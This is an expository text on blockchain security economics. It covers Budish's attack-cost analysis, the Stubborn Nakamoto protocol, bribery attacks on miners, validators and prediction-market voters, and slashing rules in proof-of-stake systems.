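The size of V is the most speculative part of the calculation, and Budish acknowledges that there is no perfect way to model it. His argument depends on how much money people move with Bitcoin. In Bitcoin's early days, a thief could hardly have gained more than $1,000, so 2.5 cents per payment would have been enough to deter her. If banks used Bitcoin to move ordinary amounts of money, thieves could try to steal those amounts too.

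### Buying a way past the threshold

Budish calls the condition mNc > V "incentive compatibility". When it holds, a potential attacker does best by leaving the system alone. Lamport and his colleagues would instead have counted her among the traitors and asked how many traitors the system could tolerate. In Budish's model, the equilibrium condition and the attack condition are both economic. Free entry determines how much honest people mine, and the attack condition compares one very large deviation with staying out. A saboteur who does not want money fits the model only if V includes what the damage is worth to her.

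Other economists had already shown that following the longest chain is a Nash equilibrium, but they assumed that every miner was small. A player with enough money could also deviate by buying a majority of the mining power.

Budish also argues that Nakamoto was wrong to think about security as computer scientists did in the 1980s. Nakamoto's guarantee has the same form as theirs, with a limit of a half instead of a third. Such a limit is useful to a company whose own servers rarely fail together, but in an anonymous system with free entry, the share of faulty machines depends on how many an attacker buys. *On the Viability of Open-Source Financial Rails* (Leshno, Pass and Shi, 2024) makes the same point but draws a different conclusion.

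The charge seems fair, though Nakamoto did argue informally that someone with most of the computing power would earn more by mining honestly than by stealing back payments. But this cannot be true for every V, and Nakamoto did not work out how large the reward would have to be. Budish's condition keeps the threshold, since the attacker needs A to be greater than 1, and adds the cost of crossing it.

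Budish found no majority attack on Bitcoin or Ethereum up to 2024, but he lists several on smaller currencies that split off from them. In May 2018, an attacker took $18.6 million from Bitcoin Gold, about three-quarters of the currency's average daily volume in the preceding week. Ethereum Classic suffered three attacks in August 2020, the last of which replaced about a day's worth of blocks. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) cites MIT's Digital Currency Initiative, which explains that renting enough computing power to overwhelm a small network is fairly cheap.

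### When the attack pays for itself

The condition mNc > V includes the attacker's costs but omits part of her income. Once her chain is the longest, it becomes the official record, and she collects its block rewards.

She mines at A times the honest rate for the time it takes honest miners to add T blocks, so she adds m blocks on average and earns mp. Her costs are mNc. Since free entry has made Nc equal to p, her net cost is

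mNc − mp = 0

Honest miners break even, and her blocks earn the same rewards as theirs, so she breaks even too and keeps V as profit.

The proof assumes that the attacker's computing power costs no more than anyone else's, even if she needs it for only a few hours. It also assumes that the test does not become harder while she is mining and that the attack does not reduce the currency's value. Budish considers these ideal conditions unrealistic and treats the result as a benchmark.

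To see how much the assumptions matter, suppose that the attacker's costs are higher than the honest miners' by a fraction κ, and that the attack lowers the currency's value by a fraction d. Her rewards and her loot then both lose value, and her net cost is

mp(κ + d) + dV

In the base case, m = 20 and the reward is $250,000. If κ is 10% and d is 5%, an attack worth $4 million is profitable. The computing power costs more than $5 million, but the rewards reduce the net cost to $950,000. To deter the attack, the reward would have to be about 32% of V per block instead of 5%.

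Leshno and colleagues prove a similar result for miners who can rent computing power as needed. They add that the attack costs nothing however large the reward is, and that a merchant cannot prevent it by watching the network or waiting longer. A larger reward makes mining more expensive, but it raises the attacker's income by the same amount. Budish's inequality p > V/m therefore describes a case that favours the defender, in which the attacker cannot keep what she mines.

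### A future to lose

Most business partners trust each other without continually spending money to deter cheating. Suppose two traders deal once per period, and each gains τ if both are honest. A trader who cheats an honest partner gains b, which is more than τ, but the partner never trusts her again and both get nothing from then on. Let δ be the value today of receiving 1 in the next period.

A trader who stays honest for ever receives

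τ + δτ + δ²τ + … = τ/(1 − δ)

A trader who cheats today receives b and nothing afterwards. Honesty is therefore at least as good if b ≤ τ/(1 − δ). Subtracting today's honest gain, τ, from both sides gives

b − τ ≤ δτ/(1 − δ)

The left side is the extra gain from cheating today, and the right side is the future value the cheater gives up. If δ is 0.9, the right side is 9τ. A relationship that brings in 100 per period is therefore enough to deter cheating that would bring in up to 1,000.

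The cheat suffers a stock loss, because she loses the whole accumulated value of the relationship at once. Honest traders pay nothing to maintain this threat and profit from each deal, although building the relationship may have taken some investment. A small Bitcoin miner has no such future to lose, because free entry has reduced her profit to zero. In her case, τ is zero, and so is the sum on the right side. To deter a theft worth 1,000, Bitcoin's users must therefore pay miners 1,000 over every period of the same length as an attack.

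The same inequality explains the treasurer's record. If her job is worth $20,000 a year more to her than her next best option, and δ is 0.9, keeping it is worth $200,000. That is enough to deter her from stealing the petty cash for as long as she expects to stay, but not enough to deter her from stealing a pension fund.

Budish thinks repeated dealings alone would rarely be enough for high finance either, because the profit on a transaction is usually small compared with the amount that changes hands. For example, a broker who earns $1 on each deal and could steal $1,000 will be honest only if δ is at least 0.999.

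### Guards, police and courts

Budish compares Bitcoin to a bank that relies entirely on the guards at its door. Such a bank needs enough guards that overpowering them would cost more than the vault's contents are worth. An ordinary bank needs fewer because it can call the police and a robber risks prison. The same police can protect many banks, as long as criminals do not rob them all at once.

Courts can protect even more transactions. In Budish's example, one person hands over assets worth V, and the other can either complete a deal that benefits them both or keep the assets. Without courts, the second person would keep them, so the first never hands them over. If a court can return the assets and impose a fine, the second person would lose money by cheating, so the two complete the deal. Because the court then doesn't have to act, the capacity to punish one cheat can deter thousands.

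If police and courts have a fixed cost F, and guards and other local protection cost g per dollar of transactions, the total cost per dollar is

F/(volume of transactions) + g

The first part falls as volume grows. For Bitcoin, the corresponding cost is V divided by the volume during the time an attack takes, and this cost does not fall if thieves can steal more from a busier system.

Budish estimates that trust in the United States costs at most roughly 0.1% of transaction volume. He adds about $300 billion a year for police, prisons and courts to about $800 billion for the financial industry, and compares the total with at least $1 quadrillion in transactions. In his base case for Bitcoin, security costs 30% of the volume if an attacker can double-spend one hour's average volume.

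The court in his example recognises every cheat and always collects the fine. If the police caught only one thief in ten, the fine would have to be more than nine times the amount stolen, and few thieves could pay that after a billion-dollar theft. Prison helps, but only against people the police can identify. Leshno and colleagues also emphasise the cost of relying on established firms. Payment companies collected $2.2 trillion worldwide in 2022, and regulators often accuse them of abusing their market power. Bitcoin's miners cannot charge monopoly prices because anyone can start mining.

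### Equipment that becomes worthless

Nobody has attacked Bitcoin, even though doing so seems cheap. Budish's explanation is that an attacker might lose much more than the running costs. Since 2013, most miners have used chips that are extremely efficient at Bitcoin's test and useless for almost everything else. An attacker who had bought such chips would lose their full value if the attack destroyed confidence in the currency.

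Let C be the price of one unit of equipment, r the cost of capital for the time it takes to add a block, and μ the share of the reward that pays for equipment. Miners spend NrC on equipment for each block, and this equals μp, so all their equipment together is worth

NC = μp/r

An outsider needs at least as much equipment as the honest miners have. If she would lose all of it, an attack does not pay as long as NC > V, which means that

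p > (r/μ)V

Budish estimates that equipment accounts for 40% of mining costs. He uses an annual cost of capital of 50%, or about 0.0008% per block, because the chips soon become outdated. A reward of $250,000 then supports equipment worth $12.5 billion, which roughly matches the retail price of the machines. Including the stock loss cuts the reward needed per block from 5% of V to 0.002%, a 2,500-fold reduction, even though the miners' daily income stays the same. The yearly cost of deterring a $100 billion attack falls from about two and a half times the world's output to just over $100 billion.

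But the attacker has to lose the equipment somehow. If she loses it because the currency collapses, honest owners lose their savings too, and people who had bet on a falling price could profit by attacking. Bitcoin futures worth about $24 billion were outstanding on cryptocurrency exchanges in April 2024. Collapse also does not deter attackers who own no equipment, such as someone who pays existing miners to attack. A court could take the equipment away, but Nakamoto wanted a system that did not need courts. Other blockchains require participants to lock up deposits that the system can confiscate, although a large enough attacker may be able to prevent the confiscation.

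The attacker might also lose the stolen money if Bitcoin's users agree to restore the old chain. Budish accepts that this makes attacks harder, but objects that a system designed to need no trusted people would then depend on some. If the users also changed the test to make the attacker's chips useless, honest miners' chips would become useless too, and the next attacker would have only running costs to consider. He also asks whether a bank such as Goldman Sachs could count on Bitcoin enthusiasts to return billions of dollars when the longest chain shows that the money belongs to somebody else. The victim could instead rent a majority of the computing power and rebuild the old chain, but every large user would then have to be ready to do this at any time.

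### A record that nobody reverses

Leshno and colleagues think users' ability to restore the record may explain Bitcoin's safety better than miners' incentives. They point out that Ethereum's users changed its record in 2016 to return stolen funds, while Ethereum Classic rejects such interventions and has suffered several attacks. This is weak evidence, because Ethereum Classic is much smaller and therefore cheaper to attack. But it led them to ask whether computers could protect the record automatically.

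Bitcoin's miners accept a longer chain even if it arrives hours late, because the delay may have an innocent cause. If North and South America lost contact with each other, miners on each continent would build their own chain, and the longest-chain rule would bring them back to a single chain once contact resumed. A majority attacker behaves as if she had lost contact too.

Leshno and colleagues propose a modified protocol called Stubborn Nakamoto, in which computers never reverse a payment they have accepted as final. Suppose messages between honest computers take at most ten seconds, and these computers pass on everything they receive. Each honest computer then follows three steps.

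1. It certifies a block once enough later blocks have followed it on the longest chain the computer has seen. Bitcoin's users would usually treat the block as final at this point. If the computer has certified a conflicting block, it halts, which means that it stops mining and certifying new blocks.
2. It waits 20 seconds, twice the maximum delay. If it has seen a conflicting block that another honest computer might have certified, it halts. Otherwise, it finalises the block.
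3. It checks again 40 seconds after certifying the block, and halts if such a conflict has appeared.

To see why this works, suppose Ana's computer certifies a block at noon and finalises it 20 seconds later. Could Ben's computer finalise a conflicting block? If his computer certified that block by 12:00:10, the news would reach Ana's by 12:00:20, and hers would halt instead of finalising. If his certified it later, Ana's chain would already have reached him, and his own check would reveal the conflict. In neither case do both computers finalise their blocks. (Ana's chain may grow while Ben's message is on its way, so her computer compares his chain with the longest one it had seen 20 seconds earlier.)

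This argument assumes nothing about the attacker's computing power or goals. The payment to the exchange is safe even if she controls 99% of the mining and is willing to lose a fortune to reverse the payment. Like the proofs about faulty machines, this is a worst-case guarantee, but it doesn't require the number of faulty machines to stay below a threshold.

The guarantee depends on the time limit for messages. If an attacker cuts a merchant's computer off from the network, she can feed it a false chain that it will accept as final. If the protocol requires six blocks, this costs her six blocks' worth of mining, or $1.5 million at a reward of $250,000 per block. She might recover this cost under Bitcoin's rule by making everyone else adopt her chain, but under Stubborn Nakamoto other computers reject it, so she loses the money.

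### Stopping and starting again

An attacker with a majority can still force the honest computers to halt by publishing a conflicting chain at the right moment. Earlier work showed that when newcomers can join at any time, no protocol can both keep its records consistent and keep adding to them against a strong enough attacker. Leshno and colleagues chose consistency. Their protocol keeps working as long as honest miners have a sufficient majority, which is roughly the same condition Bitcoin requires.

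After a halt, users have to restart the system from outside by announcing a new starting block, much as Nakamoto announced the first one. Leshno and colleagues prove that this block can come from the records of any honest computer. If any honest computer had finalised a payment before the halt, every other honest computer had at least provisionally accepted it, so the restart preserves it.

They also prove that no protocol with free entry can do without outside help. Suppose one could always recover by itself once most machines were honest again. An attacker could secretly run a much larger copy of the network, in which every machine follows the rules but records different payments, and then connect it to the real one. A newcomer would find two groups of machines with different histories. If the larger group were honest and the smaller one belonged to the attacker, the protocol would have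 to recover and give her the larger group's record. She would see exactly the same thing if the larger group were the attacker's, so the protocol would give her the attacker's record. Even without an attack, a newcomer already has to ask somebody which chain is Bitcoin and which is Bitcoin Cash, because the two share their early history.

Budish replies that Stubborn Nakamoto replaces a security problem with the problem that the system can stop. He thinks it could work if an outside authority, such as the law, restarted the system, but he wonders what the anonymous miners would then contribute. Leshno and colleagues answer that the system needs help only after an attack, and that the helper has very little discretion. This weakens the Goldman Sachs example, since users would copy a record instead of judging who deserved the money. However, they would still have to choose an honest computer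 to copy from, and the theorem assumes they choose correctly. People who were online before the attack could probably do this, but a newcomer could not.

Both sides agree that mining rewards cannot protect Bitcoin's existing rule from an attacker who can rent computing power cheaply and keep what she mines. Budish's inequality also holds for any system in which a majority can profitably reverse payments. But Stubborn Nakamoto is a counterexample to the claim that free entry always makes such reversals possible. In a December 2025 summary, Leshno and colleagues say that their protocol's security does not require costly rewards. They have proved this for one part of security, the accuracy of the payment record.

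Their proof does not show that the system can keep running without rewards. To force a halt, an attacker must mine a conflicting chain, which the users discard when they restart. If this takes six blocks, it costs her about 6p, so a halt is unprofitable as long as p > V/6, where V is now what a halt is worth to her. This has the same form as Budish's third equation. A halt would usually be worth less than a theft, because it is temporary and transfers no money to the attacker. But if someone who had bet against the currency could make $1 billion from a halt, deterring her would take a reward of about $167 million per block.

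## When an attacker can bribe ordinary participants

An attacker who wants a majority of Bitcoin's computing power can rent machines or bribe the miners who already own them. Those miners may have followed the rules for years because it was in their interest, but a bribe changes their incentives.

Bribery therefore needs both kinds of analysis. A worst-case guarantee takes the number of faulty players as given. Suppose a hundred people vote, and the result stays acceptable as long as no more than 33 misbehave. If each would misbehave for $10, the guarantee protects only against attackers who stand to gain less than $340, the price of 34 bribes. The threshold determines how many people the attacker must bribe, and their incentives determine the price of each bribe. Abraham and colleagues' strong resilience covers coalitions in which one member pays the others, but only up to a size *k* that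 the designer chose in advance, and a briber can recruit more than *k* people.

Even $340 may be too high an estimate, because it assumes that the briber has to pay everyone she bribes.

### A bribe that costs nothing

Some blockchain systems need facts from the outside world, such as who won an election. Participants vote on the answer and earn a reward if they vote with the majority. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes an attack that Andrew Miller devised against such systems.

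Suppose 101 people vote on whether a false statement is true (1) or false (0). Each gets 10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. Everyone voting 0 is an equilibrium, but so is everyone voting 1, as with the shared lies in Carroll's reporting scheme. A briber promises 11 to each person who votes 1, but pays only if 0 wins.

| | Most others vote 0 | Most others vote 1 |
|---|---|---|
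| **Vote 0** | 10 | 0 |
| **Vote 1, without the promise** | 0 | 10 |
| **Vote 1, with the promise** | 11 | 10 |

With the promise, voting 1 is better in both columns, so it is a dominant strategy. (If the other 100 votes split evenly, the last voter decides the majority and gets 10 either way.) If everyone follows it, 1 wins and the briber owes nothing. In general, if the reward is P, she promises P + ε, where ε is any small amount.

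The promise insures voters against voting for the losing side. Even a voter who is sure the attack will fail has a reason to join it, since she expects 11 instead of 10. Like the court in Budish's example, the briber changes people's behaviour without ever having to make the promised payment.

The voters must believe that she will pay, though. If 0 wins, as many as 50 people may have voted 1, and she would owe them 550. Buterin suggests using a trusted escrow agent or a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays automatically when its conditions are met. The attack also requires that she can find out how each person voted and that nobody makes a rival offer.

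The argument also assumes that voters care only about money, but the attack can still be free if they feel guilty about voting falsely. Suppose each voter would pay 2 to avoid that guilt. If the others are honest, a voter earns 10 by voting honestly, while lying is worth only 9 after subtracting the guilt. But the briber can raise her promise to 13, which still costs her nothing if everyone accepts. The free attack fails only if guilt outweighs the reward of 10, because voters would then want payment even when the false answer wins.

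Buterin applies the same argument to Bitcoin, where a block was then worth 25 bitcoins and miners on the losing chain got nothing. An attacker could promise 25.01 bitcoins to anyone who mined on her chain and lost. If she stole from many merchants at once, no single victim would have a strong reason to pay for a defence. Buterin acknowledges that Bitcoin has survived anyway, and suggests that there may be enough altruistic miners to make attackers doubt they would succeed.

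### Why small participants are cheap to bribe

Budish explained Bitcoin's safety by arguing that an attack might destroy confidence in the currency and make mining equipment worthless. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, argues that even with this risk, small miners need very little compensation for taking part, because each of them hardly affects whether the attack succeeds. Leshno and colleagues make the similar point that a collapse hurts every miner, including those who refused to help.

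Suppose a miner will earn U in the future if Bitcoin survives and nothing if the attack succeeds. She would earn a much smaller amount, u, by mining honestly during the attack.

| | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Take part** | 0 | U |
| **Refuse** | u | U + u |

In each column, refusing is worth only u more to a miner than taking part. Whether she keeps U depends almost entirely on the other miners. If her participation raises the attack's chance of success by at most q, she loses at most u + qU by taking part, so a slightly larger bribe is enough to persuade her.

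Newman estimates that the miners' future earnings might equal the rewards for about 200,000 blocks, or a little under four years of mining. At $250,000 per block, compensating all the miners would cost $50 billion. But if each miner has a thousandth of the computing power and thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that her choice will be decisive, bribes totaling $50 million are enough. For an attack lasting 20 blocks, the attacker would also pay $5 million for lost rewards.

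If the miners were ten times smaller, each would have a tenth as much to lose and be about a tenth as likely to decide whether the attack succeeds. Each would need a hundredth of the compensation, so the total for ten times as many miners would fall to $5 million. Spreading power among many miners protects Bitcoin against any one of them, but it also makes a majority cheaper to bribe. If all the miners believed the attack would succeed, the briber would only have to replace their lost rewards.

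Gradwohl and Kalai's large games were robust because no player had much effect on another. Miners also have little effect on one another, but this limits the damage only when few of them deviate, and a briber can make the same offer to every miner.

Newman's low price depends on small miners controlling well over half the computing power. A miner with 30% of it would often expect to decide the result and would therefore want much more money. Small miners might also want more if they expected a close race. Newman therefore designs a version that pays for each block separately, with higher payments for blocks that matter more to the result. He proves that taking part is then the only equilibrium for small miners, provided that they trust the attacker to pay.

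### Buying votes on Ethereum

Ethereum relies on validators, who lock up deposits and vote on which blocks to accept. Their deposits were worth about $115 billion in 2025, and many people regard that sum as the cost of attacking the network. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues, 2025) presents smart contracts that pay validators to break the rules, and calculates that bribes totalling less than 0.09 ether, about $334, could make the network discard a recent block.

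The bribe can be small because it only has to slightly exceed what a validator earns for a single vote, which is very little. Validators who accept do not risk their deposits, because Ethereum confiscates deposits for offences such as voting for two conflicting blocks, and this briber asks only for a vote for the wrong block.

The attack is much more limited than a takeover, however. It removes one block, and the briber must already be due to propose the next two. A briber with a tenth of all deposits would also need validators holding nearly half of the remaining deposits to accept the bribe. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues agree that the $115 billion figure is the right measure for a long-term takeover.

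They estimate that gaining lasting influence would cost far more. The largest group of validators held about 23.9% of deposits. To raise its share to 33%, which could threaten Ethereum's ability to keep running, it could pay about 318,000 other validators to leave. Each would want about 9.23 ether to give up years of future rewards, for a total of roughly $13 billion. The group would need a large profit from outside Ethereum to make this worthwhile.

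### Paying experts enough to resist

Voters in Buterin's example are paid for agreeing with one another because nobody can check the answer. When the answer becomes known later, a designer can pay people for accuracy instead. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, calculate how much the designer must pay to make bribery unprofitable.

In one example, a city asks experts for the probability of a severe flood within five years. It invests $30 million in flood barriers, plus $100 million times the average forecast. Five years later, it pays the experts using a scoring rule, a formula that gives each of them the highest expected payment for an honest forecast. A construction company earns 5% of whatever the city invests, and it can offer the experts a share of the investment.

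Suppose the city budgets $5 million to pay 20 experts, and the company promises each expert 0.1% of the investment. If an expert raises her forecast by six percentage points, her expected payment from the city falls by $150, because a scoring rule penalizes small lies very lightly. The investment rises by $300,000, which earns her $300 from the company, so she exaggerates. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that if experts have such a stake in the decision, no finite budget can guarantee an undistorted decision unless the city ignores the forecasts.

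But the company also has to profit from the bribes. If all 20 experts exaggerate by six points, the investment rises by $6 million and the company earns an extra $300,000. The promised bribes, however, total 2% of the *whole* investment. If the city would otherwise have spent $50 million, they come to over $1.1 million, so the company would lose money by bribing the experts. With a budget of only $500,000, the same promise would raise each forecast by 60 points and the investment by $60 million, and bribery would be profitable.

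Let B be the city's payment budget, v the briber's gain per dollar invested, and S the sensitivity of the decision, which measures how strongly it responds to each report. Under a payment rule that Wüthrich and colleagues designed, all experts report honestly if

B/v ≥ 6S / (the smallest possible investment)

When the city uses the average of n forecasts, S is at most L²/n, where L is how much the investment would rise if every forecast went from 0 to 1. Here L is 100, v is 0.05 and the smallest investment is 30 (in millions of dollars), so a budget of 100/n is enough.

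| Experts | Sufficient budget |
|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million |
| 20 | $5 million |
| 100 | $1 million |

A less sensitive decision also helps. Halving L cuts the sufficient budget to a quarter, but the city then responds less to what the experts know. Wüthrich and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that no payment rule can prevent bribery in every case if the budget is too small relative to the briber's stake and the sensitivity. If the decision jumps at a cutoff, as when the city builds only if the average forecast exceeds 80%, no finite budget is enough.

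Adding experts makes bribery harder here, whereas dividing computing power among more miners made it easier. Newman's attacker pays each miner for that miner's own actions, but the construction company pays for the city's decision. One expert among a hundred can hardly change that decision, so the offer barely tempts her. The theorem does not cover bribes paid directly for forecasts. If the company could see the forecasts and pay for them, it could spend $3,000 to compensate all 20 experts for exaggerating by six points, and earn $300,000.

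### The Ukraine minerals vote

On Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. Somebody proposes the outcome after the event, and if anyone disputes it, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the outcome. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that about 1.5% of proposals are disputed. Votes stay secret until they are all in, and those who vote incorrectly lose some of their tokens. Polymarket still used this system in autumn 2026, according to *Whether Is Not When* (2026).

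In March 2025, Polymarket traders could bet on whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's proposed minerals deal before April. The contract settled as "yes" although Ukraine and the United States had reached no official agreement. CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) reported that BornTooLate.Eth, one of the five largest participants in UMA's votes, had voted "yes" with about 1.3 million tokens. Polymarket admitted that the result contradicted its own clarification of the contract but refused to give refunds. UMA's supporters denied that the vote was an attack.

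CoinDesk reported no bribe, so the case is evidence about concentrated voting power. The motive is also unclear. The tokens would have cost over $2 million, the holder had begun buying them more than a year earlier, and the contract's biggest winner made only about $55,000. If the holder and the winner were the same person, a 3% fall in the token's price would have wiped out the gain.

Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, found that the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of votes and the largest thirteen controlled over 65%, enough to pass a decision. One person may own several wallets, so the true concentration could be higher. If no single holder had enough votes in March, others must have voted "yes" too. Some may have believed "yes" was correct, but Rahman and colleagues point out that voters who lose money for being in the minority may be afraid to contradict a large holder.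 Secret ballots give only limited protection if voters reveal their intentions beforehand. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes voters arguing over cases in an online chatroom.

After a later dispute, UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that token holders have a strong incentive to be honest because manipulation would make their tokens worthless. This argument is more convincing for large holders than for small ones. Suppose a false ruling would reduce the total value of the tokens by $10 million. Someone with 20% of them would lose $2 million and might well decide the vote. Someone with 0.01% would lose $1,000, almost certainly regardless of how she voted. Concentrated ownership therefore makes bribery more expensive, but it also lets a few people control the result without bribing anyone.

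Most disputed rulings do not look corrupt. Wen, Zhou and Huang (*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, 2026) asked language models to settle 259 disputed contracts using only information available before UMA's decision. The best model agreed with UMA on 232 of them. The other 27 may include honest disagreements, since some disputes depend on wording, such as whether the jacket Ukraine's president wore to a NATO summit was part of a "suit".

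### Counter-bribes, secrecy and penalties

Someone who would suffer from a false result can also promise payments. Suppose a defender in the 101-person vote offers 11 to each honest voter if 1 wins. The minority now gets 11 and the majority 10, whichever side wins, so everyone wants to be on the losing side. The result is unpredictable, and the attack is no longer free, because the briber must pay her supporters if 0 wins. To make honesty dominant again, the defender must also pay each honest voter more than 1 when 0 wins, or more than 101 in total. The briber can raise this cost by promising more, and she pays nothing if nobody votes 1.

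The voters could also exploit the briber if 51 of them voted 0 and 50 voted 1. The truth would win, and the briber would owe 550. Nobody could gain by switching alone, but if one of the 51 voted 1 by mistake, 1 would win and the other 50 honest voters would get nothing. A wider margin would be safer, but each honest voter could then gain by switching. Buterin also considers having voters choose at random, and finds that this fails because each voter does better by always voting 1.

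A permanently secret ballot is a stronger defence because the briber cannot tell whom to pay. She can still reward everyone if the false answer wins, but a voter unlikely to affect the result has little reason to respond. UMA's ballots lack this protection because they become public after the vote, when a smart contract could still pay the bribes. Rahman and colleagues also favour drawing voters at random and letting losers appeal to larger panels, which raises the cost of corruption only in cases that stay in dispute.

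Deposits increase the money a briber needs to make her promise credible. If losing voters forfeit 1,000 each, she must promise each voter 1,011 instead of 11, and show that she could pay 50,550 in total instead of 550. This deters bribers who don't have the money, but if voters believe her promise, she still pays nothing. The penalty can also help her, because once voters expect the false answer to win, they risk their deposits by voting honestly.

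A penalty for provable misbehaviour does not have this weakness, because a small participant who is likely to ignore the harm to the whole system would still care about losing her own deposit. If a miner or validator would lose a deposit D for taking part in an attack, whether or not it succeeded, her price would rise from u + qU to u + qU + D. However, some harmful actions, such as the votes in the Ethereum study, are not punishable. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues suggest higher rewards for honest validators, payments to whistleblowers who expose bribery, and a faster protocol that would make each block final before a briber could replace it.

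## Deposits, confiscation and who enforces the penalty

In a proof-of-stake blockchain such as Ethereum, a validator's voting power depends on the coins she has locked up. Such systems pay validators a little for each block to keep them working, and they hold a much larger deposit to deter a one-off attack.

Tendermint, a voting protocol for blockchains whose validators post deposits, uses fees to encourage participation and deposits to deter conflicting signatures. According to *Design Choices in Tendermint BFT Consensus* (2026), its basic version shares each block's fees among the validators whose recorded signatures helped confirm it. A validator who stays silent for too many blocks in a row loses her place and perhaps a small fee. One who signs two conflicting blocks loses part of her deposit. Ethereum also confiscates deposits, or "slashes" validators, for a short list of offences, which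 includes proposing two different blocks at the same height. eth2book's *Part 2*, a technical guide to Ethereum, describes slashing as closer to a punishment than a penalty, because the validator loses a significant sum and has to leave.

Suppose 100 validators each lock up $1 million and want a 3% annual return, so users pay them $3 million a year in total. Confirming a block takes more than two-thirds of the votes, which means at least 67. Two conflicting blocks need at least 134 votes, so at least 34 validators must have voted for both, and their signatures prove it. If all 34 lose their whole deposits, the attack costs them $34 million. Users pay the $3 million every year, while the $34 million is a one-time loss of capital that honest validators never bear.

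Careless validators may also be penalized, however, since badly configured software can sign twice. *The cryptoeconomics of slashing* (Kannan and Deb, a16z crypto, 2023) suggests light penalties when only a small share of the deposits is at fault and heavy ones when many validators offend together, as Ethereum does. One double signature is probably a mistake and can do little harm, but 34 at the same moment look like an attack.

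### Confiscation and collapse

A collapse in the currency's price is a weak deterrent to bribery, as it is for Bitcoin's miners, because it hurts validators who refuse the bribe as well as those who accept. Kannan and Deb compare this deterrent with slashing. Let D be a validator's deposit and R her reward for honest work. A briber offers her B₁ if the attack fails and B₂ if it succeeds.

| | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
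|---|---|---|
| **Collapse only: refuse** | D + R | 0 |
| **Collapse only: accept** | D + B₁ | B₂ |
| **Slashing: refuse** | D + R | D |
| **Slashing: accept** | B₁ | B₂ |

If collapse is the only threat, this is the P + epsilon attack again. Any B₁ above R and any B₂ above zero is enough, so a successful attack costs the briber almost nothing. With slashing, B₂ must exceed D. A briber who needs a third of N validators must therefore pay at least (N/3) × D, or $34 million in the example.

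Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, turn the difference between the two threats into a definition. They call a protocol "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" if it punishes attackers without harming anyone else. To leave collapse out of the calculation, they hold the price of coins and equipment fixed. The protocol must then meet two conditions:

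what honest players can recover ≥ what they have invested, at all times

what attackers can recover < what they have invested, at some time after the attack

An attack here means that honest participants end up with conflicting records. The definition ignores what the attackers steal, so an "expensive" attack can still be profitable if they steal more than they lose in confiscated deposits. A protocol also meets the definition trivially when there are too few attackers to create a conflict. The definition therefore matters only above the fault threshold, where the worst-case guarantee no longer holds and the designer has to rely on incentives.

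### A half, a third and two-thirds

How far above the threshold the protection can extend depends on what the designer assumes about the validators and the network.

| Honest participants | Messages | Can the protocol punish only the attackers? |
|---|---|---|
| May go offline at any time | Arrive within a known limit | Not if attackers may hold half of the resources |
| Stay online if they hold deposits | May be late for an unknown period | Not if attackers may hold a third |
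| Stay online if they hold deposits | Arrive within a known limit | Yes, if attackers hold less than two-thirds of the deposits |

The impossibility result in the top row applies to Bitcoin and every other protocol that lets honest participants come and go. Suppose two groups, North and South, have equal resources, and North is malicious. North sends South nothing and builds its own record, behaving exactly as honest participants would if South had gone offline. South has to carry on alone, because the protocol must keep working when participants leave. North then publishes its record.

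A newcomer at this point sees two groups that each seem to have followed the rules while the other was silent. If the protocol punishes North, it would also punish North in the mirror-image case, where South was malicious. If it punishes neither, the attack costs nothing. Leshno and colleagues used a similar symmetry to show that a halted blockchain needs outside help. Deposits do not remove this symmetry, so the result also covers proof-of-stake systems that follow the longest chain.

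If all honest depositors must stay online, silence becomes suspicious and this argument fails. Slow messages create another difficulty. Suppose East, Centre and West each hold a third of the deposits, and only Centre is malicious. Messages between East and West are delayed, but Centre can reach both and tells each that it has heard nothing from the other. A protocol that tolerates faults in just under a third of the system has to keep running in both East and West. (The proof adjusts the group sizes slightly to fit the exact threshold.) East and Centre confirm one record, West and Centre confirm another, and Centre's members withdraw their deposits in both.

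When the messages finally arrive, East and West can prove that Centre cheated, but there is nothing left to confiscate. Even a collapse in the currency's price would not hurt Centre's members if they had already sold their coins.

### Why withdrawals have to be slow

Centre escapes the penalty because it can leave before East and West compare their records. To prevent this, either confirming payments or returning deposits must take longer than the slowest message. Delaying the return of deposits does less harm, because a validator can wait a week for her money.

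Budish and colleagues therefore use two time limits. Messages normally take perhaps a second, and the protocol confirms payments at that speed. In an emergency, honest validators may need a day or a week to reach one another, possibly outside the network. The protocol holds departing validators' deposits for longer than that. Ethereum also makes validators wait before withdrawing.

Budish and colleagues' protocol extends Tendermint, which has two rounds of voting on each block. They show that with two rounds, proof of an attack may not reach honest validators before the attackers withdraw their deposits. Adding a third round ensures that every honest validator receives the proof in time, as long as attackers hold less than two-thirds of the deposits, because no block can then go through without some honest votes.

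The honest validators must then agree on a corrected record. Budish and colleagues use a version of Dolev and Strong's broadcast protocol, with a long pause between rounds, because the attacker may still be able to block an ordinary vote. For example, an attacker who started with five-ninths of the deposits and lost a third of the total would still have two-ninths, which is a third of what remains and enough to block a vote. Attackers who started with less than two-thirds now hold less than half of the remaining deposits, so an honest majority can sign the new record.

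The penalty does not grow with the attacker's size, because an attack needs only a third of all deposits to misbehave and the protocol may not punish a validator who has done nothing provably wrong. An attacker with exactly a third of all deposits can lose everything, but one with half can limit her loss to two-thirds of her own deposits by using only those in the attack. The protocol can guarantee punishment for attackers who control more than two-thirds of all deposits if the designer accepts a system that stops more easily. For example, a protocol that has to keep running only when faulty validators control less than 20% of deposits can punish attackers who control up to 80%.

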